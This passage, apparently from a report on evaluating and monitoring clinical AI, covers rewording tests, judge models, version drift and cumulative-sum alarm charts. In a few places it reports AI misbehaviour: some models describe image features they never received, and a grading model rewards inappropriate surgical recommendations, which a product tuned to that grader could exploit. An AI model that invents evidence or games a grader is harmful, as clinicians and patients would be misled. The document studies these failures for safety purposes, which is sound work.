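*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a case changes a model's recommendation more often than rerunning the same prompt. The researchers gave three models 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, and asked for one of two recommendations. The average flip rate, or how often the recommendation changed, stayed below 9% however heavily they reworded the key phrases, compared with 3% on plain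 reruns. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). When the researchers reversed the meaning of the phrases, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred, the flip rate rose sharply, as it should. Without this check, a low flip rate might only mean that a model ignores part of the text.

Other models have been less consistent. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examined four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. This can happen when corrections offset new errors, as in the earlier blur example, or when one wrong answer replaces another. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested medical models that read images and text. Rewordings close to a negation changed 25% to 35% of answers, and the differences between kinds of rewording were larger than those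 between most models. A hospital comparing two products should therefore use the same rewordings for both.

A model that varies little between runs may still handle harder inputs badly. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 varied least between runs, but the share of entries it attempted fell the most when they were hard to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro varied most between runs and handled the hard entries best.

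The flip rate works for yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers. For longer replies, testers need a way to judge whether two replies mean the same thing. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, its tool that answers doctors' questions from UK clinical guidelines, by running 1,000 questions ten times each and comparing the replies. The replies were 94% similar in meaning on one measure and 97% on another, and most of the variation was in phrasing. But a high similarity score can hide a dangerous difference, since "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are almost the same sentence.

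Rewording exposed a different problem in SmartGuideline, which answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Participants in a February 2025 workshop, reported in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, argued that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as invented information. They also suggested that manufacturers could set an acceptable rate of invented content before approval and monitor it after release. In its later round of tests, SmartGuideline invented nothing in 436 answers and failed to answer five times. Given the sample size, the true rate of invented content could still be as high as about 0.7%.

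### Irrelevant details, contradictions and distress

Patients rarely describe their symptoms as neatly as an exam question does. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, imitated this with a set of tests called AI-MASLD, named after a fatty liver disease. Clinicians wrote 240 invented cases, 40 for each of six tests. The researchers gave seven models a clean version of each case and a version with one of these changes:

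- irrelevant details, such as a lost insurance card, that made up 30% to 50% of the text
- everyday language in place of medical terms
- a patient whose account contradicts the clinical findings
- expressions of fear or despair
- events told out of order
- a different sex, age, or urban or rural home.

The models performed similarly on the clean versions, where five of the seven identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. Their results differed much more on the contradiction test. In one case, laboratory results pointed to alcohol-related liver disease but the patient denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis.

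For this test, Shen and colleagues used a narrower flip rate, the share of a model's correct answers on the clean version that became wrong after the change.

| Model | Right, clean version | Of these, wrong after change | Flip rate | Right, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 of 40 | 9 | 27% | 29 of 40 |
| DeepSeek | 34 of 40 | 2 | 6% | 38 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 of 40 | 4 | 10% | 35 of 40 |
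| Qwen3-Max | 40 of 40 | 6 | 15% | 34 of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 of 40 | 2 | 5% | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 of 40 | 9 | 27% | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, extra medical training | 28 of 40 | 14 | 50% | 20 of 40 |

The narrower rate leaves out cases that a model got wrong at first but right after the change. DeepSeek had six of these, so it was more accurate on the contradictory cases than on the clean ones. Extra medical training seemed to make Qwen3-8B worse, although the manufacturer of a clinical product might expect it to help. With 40 cases, the estimates are rough, and even the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek was only just significant (p = 0.039).

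The researchers tested these models in December 2025 and January 2026, and suppliers have since released newer ones. Shen and colleagues warn that their rankings will soon be out of date. The cases came from clinicians at one institution, and nobody has yet shown that the scores predict what happens to patients.

In the test of sex, age and home, the model with extra training gave materially different answers in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 4 for DeepSeek. But in the published example, the second patient also complains of itchy feet, so the patient's background may not explain the whole difference.

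### When a low flip rate is misleading

The compressed model had the lowest flip rate in the table. Compression stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Shen and colleagues argue that this model seemed stable because it was too impaired to respond to the stress. They compare it to advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes in the blood can return to normal because few liver cells remain to release them.

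Their evidence comes from a separate test, in which models had to extract the medical facts from a note padded with irrelevant details. The score was

recall × purity ÷ log₁₀(length of reply + 1),

where recall is the share of the true facts that the model found, purity is the share of its stated facts that were true, and length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). The compressed model scored 1.06 on padded notes, down from 2.67 on clean ones. GPT-5 scored 4.98 on padded notes. The formula as printed cannot give a result above about 3.3, so the published scores must include an unstated scaling factor and are useful only for comparing models. A low score can also mean that a reply was long, as well as that it missed facts.

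If the emergency department's model answered "within an hour" for every patient, its flip rate would be zero, but it would be useless. Testers should therefore always report accuracy alongside the flip rate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that the model Gemma 2 had the most consistent answers across rewordings but the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5%.

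The compressed model is a less convincing example. It was right on 37 of the 40 contradictory cases, so its steady answers were mostly correct. The low flip rate would have misled a hospital only if it took the rate as evidence of how well the model extracts facts. Shen and colleagues also measured the loss from compression by comparing the compressed model with Qwen3-Max, a different model, so they cannot say how much of the weakness compression caused.

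### Removed images and shuffled options

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models that read images as well as text. They used multiple-choice questions based on cases in two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Clinicians picked out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. The researchers then ran five scored tests:

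1. Remove the image from every question.
2. Remove it from the 175 questions that need it. Guessing would give 20%.
3. Put the answer options in a different order.
4. Replace wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions.
5. Swap the image for one that makes a previously wrong option correct.

The table gives accuracy (%) before and after each change. For the third and fourth tests, it shows results without images, and for the fourth, results after the researchers replaced all the wrong options.

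| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| 1. Image removed, *JAMA* | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| 2. Needed image removed | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| 3. Options reordered | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
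| 4. Wrong options replaced | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| 5. Image swapped | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 33.2% on the NEJM questions with images and 25.3% without.

The second and fourth tests are most informative together. Four of the models did much better than guessing on questions they should not have been able to answer, and this advantage disappeared when the wrong options were irrelevant. Either the original options contained clues, or the models may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer without the image, which counts as a failure even though a doctor would prefer that response.

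The reordering result is weaker evidence, because GPT-5's fall of 5.7 points was only 10 questions out of 175, and Gu and colleagues did not compare it with a rerun without reordering. When the images were present, GPT-5 answered 8 more questions correctly after reordering, which they say may be partly random. The image swap used only 40 questions, and they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. They also read a sample of the models' explanations, without scoring them, and found some that described features of images the model had never received.

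These scores are from 2025 models and do not show how current ones perform. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the somewhat newer GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Results like these depend as much on the questions as on the models. Before a hospital relies on a reference set to monitor an image-reading model, it could remove the images and measure how far accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly changes, the set could not reveal a decline in the model's ability to read images.

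### Simulated patients who answer questions

A doctor has to work out what to ask, whereas most tests supply all the relevant facts at once. The best recent evidence on this difference comes from Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, who tested seven models, including some from late 2026, on 1,000 published NEJM cases. Each test ran as follows:

1. Software splits the case into a script for the patient, a list of test results and the final diagnosis.
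2. The model under test receives one sentence with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.
3. It asks questions or orders tests. A second language model plays the patient and answers only what it is asked. If the real patient had the test, the software returns the actual result.
4. After at most 50 turns, the model gives a diagnosis, which another language model grades.
5. In a separate run, the tested model receives the script and all the results at once.

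With the full case file, GPT-6 Luna reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 83.9% of cases, the highest rate of the seven models. When it had to question the patient, its rate fell to 47.4% and it ranked third. GLM 5.3 Flash dropped less, from 79.7% to 54.4%, and ranked first. A hospital choosing between the two using complete case files would have picked the model that diagnosed less accurately when it had to question patients.

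To find out where the losses came from, the researchers gave every model the conversations that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose to 56.3%, so much of the problem lay in choosing what to ask. But GPT-6 Luna still scored far below its result with the full file, so even GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, had missed a lot.

The drop may be a different size in ordinary care. The journal selects unusual cases, and the full file can contain a biopsy result that gives the diagnosis away. The simulated patient also volunteers no information, while real patients often do. Still, *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found the same pattern in fifteen models tested on exam cases. The models' accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, and resident physicians in matched simulations were nearly twice as accurate with fewer turns. The models'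 accuracy also varied with the simulated patient's education and fluency. A hospital whose patient population was changing could use such simulations to test a model on less fluent patients.

A test that stops after one answer would miss errors that models make later in a conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 2,437 real conversations from an online forum where doctors answer medical questions. The models' rate of wrong answers roughly tripled between the patient's first message and the third.

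### Synthetic radiology reports

Real medical text is hard to share and contains few examples of rare findings, so manufacturers may want to test on artificial text. Philips tried this with AutoImpression in the pilot phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA programme that later included Dermosight. AutoImpression drafts the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. It was at an early stage of development, and the MHRA stresses that the results do not imply any fault in it.

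Philips started from real reports in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. A language model kept the format of each report but wrote new findings, producing 4,000 synthetic reports. A model then wrote impressions for the real and synthetic reports, and another model graded those impressions.

Philips checked the synthetic reports with software that extracted diagnosis codes, and found several codes that occurred only in the synthetic set. It had deliberately sought this variety, but it means that accuracy on the synthetic set would not directly estimate accuracy on real reports. Another program scored how similar each synthetic report was to its original in medical meaning. Most scores were between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is identical.

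Two radiologists also compared 20 pairs of reports, and one said they could not tell which were synthetic. The automatic similarity scores correlated only weakly with the radiologists' ratings of clinical similarity (0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.71). The radiologists did not agree well with each other either, and their ratings of the language in the real reports were negatively correlated. MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in how to apply the scale. Automatic measures cannot be reliably checked against human ratings until people agree on what makes a good synthetic report.

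Philips also planted errors to test the grading model. Staff took 20 real and 20 synthetic reports and made five altered versions of each, for example by swapping left and right, changing the organ or adding a "not". In another set, they made small, clinically unimportant changes to see whether the grader would ignore them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes a language model makes on its own.

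### Grading by a second model

Clinicians cannot read thousands of replies every month, so many testers use a second language model as a judge. It receives the case, the reply, a marking scheme and sometimes the correct answer. In the Philips case, the judge scored impressions from 0 to 10, and two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 impressions. They agreed with the judge in 84% of their decisions on clarity, 78% on whether the impression was based on the report, 75% on accuracy and 65% on completeness.

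In these disagreements, the judge tended to give higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally suggest. If Philips had adjusted its product to raise this judge's scores, the product could have made more recommendations that radiologists considered wrong.

The MHRA uses the term circularity for the risk that one language model will confirm another's errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) explains how this could happen. Two models trained on similar text may have the same gaps in knowledge, for instance about rare diseases or patients outside Western countries. If the judge misses an error for this reason, the two models' agreement looks like evidence of accuracy. A judge may also favour replies from its own model family or, as *LLM-as-a-Judge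 in Healthcare* (2026) describes, score a reply highly because it is well written, even if its content is poor.

Shen and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, a model from outside the families they tested. Two clinicians scored a sample of the replies, and their agreement with the judge was fairly high (a weighted kappa of 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In *Hx2Dx*, by contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient and graded the diagnoses, and it was also one of the models tested.

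Judges can err toward either leniency or strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 replies. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the judges tended to be stricter than clinicians. Their scores were within one point of a clinician's 79% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were scoring, compared with 63% to 93% between clinicians. A hospital therefore has to measure its own judge's errors against clinicians before it can interpret the scores.

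Suppose clinicians find that a judge flags 70% of summaries with a serious error and 5% of those without one. This month it flags 8% of all summaries. If e is the true error rate, then

0.70e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.08,

so e is about 4.6%. Now the supplier updates the judge, and the new version flags 85% of bad summaries and 10% of good ones. On exactly the same summaries, it would flag about 13.5%. Staff could mistake this for a decline in the system that writes the summaries.

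A language model used as a judge can grade more or less severely after an update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions that graded student essays and found that severity shifted in every pair, up in some and down in others. To tell whether the judge or the system being tested has changed, a hospital can keep the system's past replies, grade them again with the new judge and have clinicians recheck a sample.

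### Running the same tests on a new version

When a supplier releases a new version of the underlying model, the manufacturer can run the same cases through both. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring

D = P(outcome from old version ≠ outcome from new version),

where the outcome is a category such as "answer", "decline to answer" or "refer to a human". It recommends using a fixed reference set together with fresh cases that differ from it. A change is not necessarily a fault, since the new version may have corrected an error. In the emergency department example, if 90 of the 1,000 notes got a different answer, clinicians could review those 90 first. They would still need to check some of the unchanged answers, because both versions could be wrong.

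Few studies have repeated the same medical tests across versions of a model. Chandak and colleagues ran their 50 dilemmas on GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The newer version was more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 92% of cases, up from 80%. But its usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases, and it gave about twice as much weight to patients' autonomy. A hospital that looked only at consistency would have missed these changes, though they were not necessarily for the worse, since the dilemmas have no agreed correct answer.

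*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, grew from 10 models in July 2026 to 28 in October, including Claude Opus 5.5. Its maintainers changed some questions and scoring during that time, so scores from its early releases cannot be compared with later ones. In October, they corrected one answer to match the current guideline and rescored the stored replies without running the models again. A hospital's reference set would need the same upkeep, since a model could otherwise lose marks for following a new guideline.

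Outside medicine, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared seven Claude models using 25 prompts. The researchers used the public website, which did not show exact version numbers, so they could track versions only by the displayed name and the date. A manufacturer needs a contract or technical access that identifies the version, or it may not know when to rerun the tests. The NHS has separately explored how to approve such updates, using a summarisation tool in the AI Airlock.

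None of these comparisons followed a product through successive updates in clinical use, so there is almost no evidence yet of how much a clinical product's flip rate changes from one update to the next.

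## Using simulation to set alarms on live data

Running the same reference set every month can show that an update has made an AI system worse, but not that the hospital's patients or scanners have changed, because the reference cases stay the same. Staff need live monitors to detect those changes, and stress tests can help them decide what to monitor. In the example hospital, the pneumonia detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 83% on X-rays converted to look like the new scanner's, so staff would want an alarm for that change in the images.

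They can use the same converted X-rays to find out whether a monitor would detect it:

1. Take past X-rays and scores from a period when the detector worked well.
2. Draw many random sequences of cases from them, run the monitor on each, and set the alarm limit so that few sequences trigger it.
3. Draw new sequences, but replace half the X-rays with converted ones from day 30 onwards.
4. Record how many runs end in an alarm, and how many days it takes.

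If only 3 in 10 simulated runs produce an alarm within a month, a month without alarms is weak evidence that the new scanner is safe, and staff should collect labels for its scans. They can also simulate changes that proved harmless in the stress tests. A monitor that raises an alarm in most of those runs will waste their time.

After a real alarm, staff return to testing. They look for what has changed in the live cases, simulate that change on the reference set and measure its effect. Researchers have tried parts of this cycle separately, mostly on past records or with artificial changes.

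### What a monitor can track

Input monitors use only the images or records that go into a system. One method is to train a second model to tell last year's inputs from this month's. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used this method with a system for diabetic retinopathy. The method detected changes in image quality, patients' other diseases and demographics. It outperformed traditional statistical tests but needed more training data.

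*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses in routine care. The model uses 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic diseases will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. Clalit's input monitor detected a real change in the data. The affected input seems to have had little influence on the predictions, since according to the article, the same change in a more important input could have altered them. A stress test that shifted each of the 48 inputs in turn could have shown staff beforehand which alarms to treat as urgent.

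Output monitors track a system's scores or the share of patients it flags. Image changes that do not affect the scores do not trigger an alarm, which spares staff some alarms about harmless changes.

These monitors give results for groups of patients, but a radiologist also needs to know whether to trust the software's answer for a single scan. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford University's ensembled monitoring model, which checks each answer from software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five other models with different designs examine the same scan. The radiologist uses the share that agree with the main software to decide whether to accept its answer, look more closely or seek a second opinion. The method does not need access to the main software's internal workings, which manufacturers usually keep secret.

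The researchers tested it on nearly 3,000 brain scans. When the main software reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy more than enough to justify the false alarms, however common bleeding was. When the software reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeding was common, but often did more harm than good if it was rare.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the monitor flags 70% of missed bleeds and 10% of correct negative results. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, the software misses 20, and the monitor flags 14 of them and gives 76 false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 have a bleed, the software misses 2, and the monitor flags one or two of them and gives about 93 false alarms.

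A hospital would need labelled scans to train the five models for each new task. In the Stanford tests, using more than about a quarter of the full training dataset brought little improvement. The monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race. Its mistakes were mostly on very faint bleeds and on features that resemble bleeding. Radiologists also find these hard and would benefit most from a second opinion on them, but high agreement is least reassuring in these cases. Fang and colleagues also recommend the method for detecting a gradual decline in performance, but the results they describe are for single scans.

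### Adding up the evidence case by case

An output monitor has to distinguish a lasting change from an unusual week. One common method, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, adds a small score to a running total after each case.

Suppose a product normally reports a certain finding in 10% of X-rays from patients of a given age and sex, and staff want to know if the odds of a positive output have doubled. The odds are now 1 to 9, and doubling them to 2 to 9 would raise the probability from 10% to about 18%. The score for each case is the logarithm of how much more likely its output would be if the odds had doubled:

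positive output: ln(0.182 ÷ 0.1) = +0.60

negative output: ln(0.818 ÷ 0.9) = −0.10.

For an expected probability p and a multiple k of the odds, a positive output scores ln[k / (1 − p + kp)] and a negative one scores ln[1 / (1 − p + kp)]. The chart is risk-adjusted because p depends on the patient. When k = 2, a positive output for an older patient with an expected probability of 0.4 adds only 0.36, because it is less surprising.

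The running total after case t is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t),

where w_t is the score for that case. If the total is 0.50, a positive output takes it to 1.10 and a negative one to 0.40. If it would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. Without this reset, the total would fall by an average of 0.026 per X-ray while the product was stable and reach about −26 after 1,000 X-rays. If the odds then doubled, the total would rise by about 0.031 per X-ray, and it would take some 850 X-rays just to get back to zero.

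The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. No simple formula gives the right limit when every patient has a different p, so analysts find it by simulating stable performance:

1. For each patient in turn, generate a positive output with that patient's expected probability p.
2. Compute the running total and record its highest point.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Choose the h that only 5% of the runs reach.

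For 900 X-rays that all have p = 0.1, h is about 6. The analyst can rerun the simulation with the odds doubled to see how quickly the chart raises an alarm. This takes about 170 X-rays on average, or five days at the example hospital's rate of 1,000 a month. A separate chart looks for a halving of the odds, which might mean the product has started to miss disease. That chart takes about twice as long to raise an alarm, because each negative output adds only 0.05.

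The 5% applies only to the simulated period. Over several years, the same limit would almost certainly produce false alarms, so a hospital should simulate the full period it plans to use the chart or decide how many false alarms a year it can accept. The expected probabilities must also be right. If the finding is rare and the baseline period was short, the estimate of p may be far too low, in which case the chart will signal drift when outputs are normal.

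### The FAMOS study

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the September 2026 study that imitated live use at two NHS trusts, used charts of this kind. Two commercial products analysed 898 chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. All the X-rays predated September 2024. The trusts kept the images on site and shared only summary statistics. Results appeared on the monitoring dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived.

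The input monitor used a neural network to describe each image with a long list of numbers, then condensed these into 27 components that captured 88% of the variation. For each image it calculated Hotelling's T², a measure of distance from the average image. When the components are uncorrelated and have the same spread, this is

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²,

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average on one component. The mean T² is then about 27, and the monitor flagged images above 53.3.

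The threshold flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, or 8.7%, but this rate can't be used to tell whether the images had changed, because the researchers set the threshold on the same X-rays. They resampled them 1,000 times, found the value that 10% of the images exceeded in each sample, and used a high estimate of that value. This method would flag nearly a tenth of any set of images used to set the threshold, however good they were. If the hospital set the threshold on images from one period and applied it to images from the next, a rise from 100 flagged images in 1,000 to 150 would suggest that the images had changed.

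The researchers say 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues. They list causes for 66 images, including poor positioning in 43, implants or other devices in 16 and artefacts in 12. They do not report how common these problems were among images the monitor did not flag.

For the outputs, the researchers made a separate chart for each product and finding, and tested for both a doubling and a halving of the odds. They used 5,000 simulations to set each alarm limit, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. There were four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. The first product began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two findings related to the aorta less often. The second began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often.

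Some or all of these alarms may be false, because FAMOS did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. The charts also adjusted only for age and sex, so a rise in the share of inpatients could have triggered an alarm even if the software worked as before.

Correcting for multiple tests makes detection slower. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 80 charts to 5%, each chart would need a false alarm rate of about 0.06%. In the example above, the limit would rise from about 6 to 10, and an alarm for doubled odds would take about 310 X-rays instead of 170. The analyst would also need far more than 5,000 simulations to set this limit, since only about three in 5,000 would reach it. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the proportion of alarms that are false, which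 is usually less strict than trying to avoid any false alarms.

The study also tracked how often people agreed with the software. At each trust, four readers assessed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions in three months. They could accept the software's output only if they agreed with all its findings. At the first trust, where the readers were experienced radiographers, agreement started at about 72% and did not change significantly. At the second, where they were senior trainee radiologists, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83% (p = 0.02). No reader's chart crossed its limits, although one came close to the upper limit and another drifted downwards. The trainees read the X-rays alongside clinical duties and on-call work, so they may have started to check the software less carefully. They may also have learned when it was reliable. The study could not distinguish between these explanations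 because it had no correct answers to compare the readings with.

The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days. The researchers tried to extract the second trust's data after this deadline, so the image and output results come only from the first trust. They recommend longer storage or automatic archiving. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

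### How long labels take to reveal a fall

Output charts are fast because every case counts immediately. Sensitivity can be measured only in patients who have the disease, and only once their labels arrive. Suppose sensitivity falls from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. The number of diseased patients needed to detect this is about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²,

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The answer is 69 patients. If a hospital sees two such patients a day and gets their labels immediately, that takes 35 days. If labels take a month to arrive, it takes more than two months. A fall to 85% would require about 253 patients, or just over four months with immediate labels.

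If 10% of patients have pneumonia, staff would have to label about 690 X-rays to find 69 cases. Checking only the X-rays that the detector flagged would take less work, but would never reveal a missed pneumonia. The calculation also assumes a single test at the end. If staff tested for a fall after every patient at the same 5% level, false alarms would become much more likely. A cumulative sum of missed and detected cases avoids this problem, as long as its limit allows for continuous checking.

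Breast screening requires many more examinations. At the cancer rate in the London study by Kelly and colleagues, finding 69 screen-detected cancers would take about 8,800 women, nearly the whole study. Cancers that the screening missed might not appear for years. The researchers estimate that checking performance in a single subgroup to within 5 percentage points would require 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the rate in their live study, it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

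Cancer outcomes were not yet available after two weeks, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a proxy. They wanted the system to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader. They also wanted its use to generate less than 2.5 times as many cases for arbitration, in which a panel settles disagreements. The system's recall rates were far above the target, so the team reset the threshold. This met the recall target at one service, but at the other the system still recalled 5.3 percentage points more women than the first reader.

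The team found the problem from the recall rate after 3,678 women had been screened. At the study's average rate, only about 29 of them would have had a screen-detected cancer, too few to test sensitivity. But a system can recall the wrong women while its recall rate stays on target. The comparison with human readers was also unstable. The readers had become more cautious about recalling women since the team collected the older data, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it.

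Weekly sensitivity figures are even harder to interpret. Octopath, which analyses cells in digital slides of cancer tissue, was another product in the AI Airlock. MHRA describes a model whose sensitivity was about 91% but varied notably from week to week, which it attributes to changes in the patient population. These figures are not evidence of performance in clinics. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* says that Octopath is for research use only, and MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication* refers to a "simulation of population drift" that workshop participants discussed.

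If a model's true sensitivity stays at 91% and a hospital sees 50 positive cases a week, the measured weekly sensitivity would still vary between about 83% and 99% by chance. The hospital could simulate many weeks at a constant 91% and compare their spread with that of its real figures. If the real figures vary much more, something other than chance is affecting them. Participants suggested monitoring this instability alongside a minimum sensitivity, since an average of 91% could include weeks in which the model performs badly.

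### Trying out monitors on known changes

Researchers can test monitors by adding a change of known size to real data and seeing whether an alarm follows. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, did this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They compared monitors that tracked the images, a classifier's outputs, or both, and none of the monitors needed labels.

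The researchers started with a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. The combined monitor detected it after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. The researchers then changed the patient mix artificially, by between 5% and 50%. The combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. A hospital cannot assume that a monitor that detects one change in its patients will detect another of the same size.

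The number of images also affected detection. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the monitor detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases tested. The example hospital would need four months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A monitor's alarm may also be unrelated to performance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, using ten types of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. They ran two public classifiers on the images and compared 200 altered X-rays with 200 reference X-rays at a time. One monitor tracked the classifier's representation, its internal numerical description of each image, and raised an alarm for 97% of the changes. Another tracked the classifier's outputs for five diseases and raised an alarm for 52%. Both rarely raised false alarms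 on unaltered images.

The higher figure might make the representation monitor look better, but the researchers showed that it also responds to changes that make no difference to the classifier's answers. The classifier's last step computes its outputs z from the representation h as

z = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed numbers learned in training. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and every output stays the same. The researchers constructed six such changes. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all of them and the output monitor for none.

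They then tested which statistics could predict how much performance would fall. They measured performance mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor. Its predictions were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for assuming that each new change would do as much harm as the average of the others. The representation statistics were no better than that assumption. For predicting a fall in AUC, however, one of the representation statistics worked best, and the shift in average probability did worse than the simple assumption. A hospital should therefore decide which kind of failure it wants to detect before choosing a monitor.

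The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. They repeated the experiment with two better classifiers and again found that only the representation monitor responded to the harmless changes. When they shifted these classifiers' outputs directly, the output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts and the representation monitor detected none. The altered images were a controlled test and did not imitate events in a particular hospital.

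In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers change. Their classifier used survey data on technology workers' mental health to predict whether a person had sought treatment, and it relied heavily on whether the person's condition interfered with work. They built a simulation of how the survey answers influence one another, then weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to 50% in 20 steps.

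The share of the classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable alarm. One monitor checked 22 inputs and sounded whenever the largest change exceeded a fixed limit. It sounded at 14 of the 21 points tested, regardless of the size of the drift, because with 22 inputs, at least one was likely to cross the limit by chance.

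The researchers had designed the drift to leave the inputs unchanged, so the input monitors were bound to miss it. The effect of label delay on a monitor of the classifier's accuracy is more informative. Each step represented less than two days of cases. The first alarm came at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with a week's delay. With a month's delay, no alarm came before the simulation ended.

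The simulation also estimated that the link could weaken by about 35% before the share of positive predictions that were correct fell below 70%, with a 95% range of 21% to 44% across repeated runs. A hospital could not detect this weakening with an input monitor, but it would know which relationship to check when labels arrived.

### Telling change from harm

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. If P₀ is the distribution of the data before release and P₁ the distribution now, the test for a change asks whether there is enough evidence to reject

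P₀ = P₁.

If M₀ and M₁ are the system's performance in the two periods, the test for harm asks whether there is enough evidence to reject

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest loss that the hospital considers acceptable.

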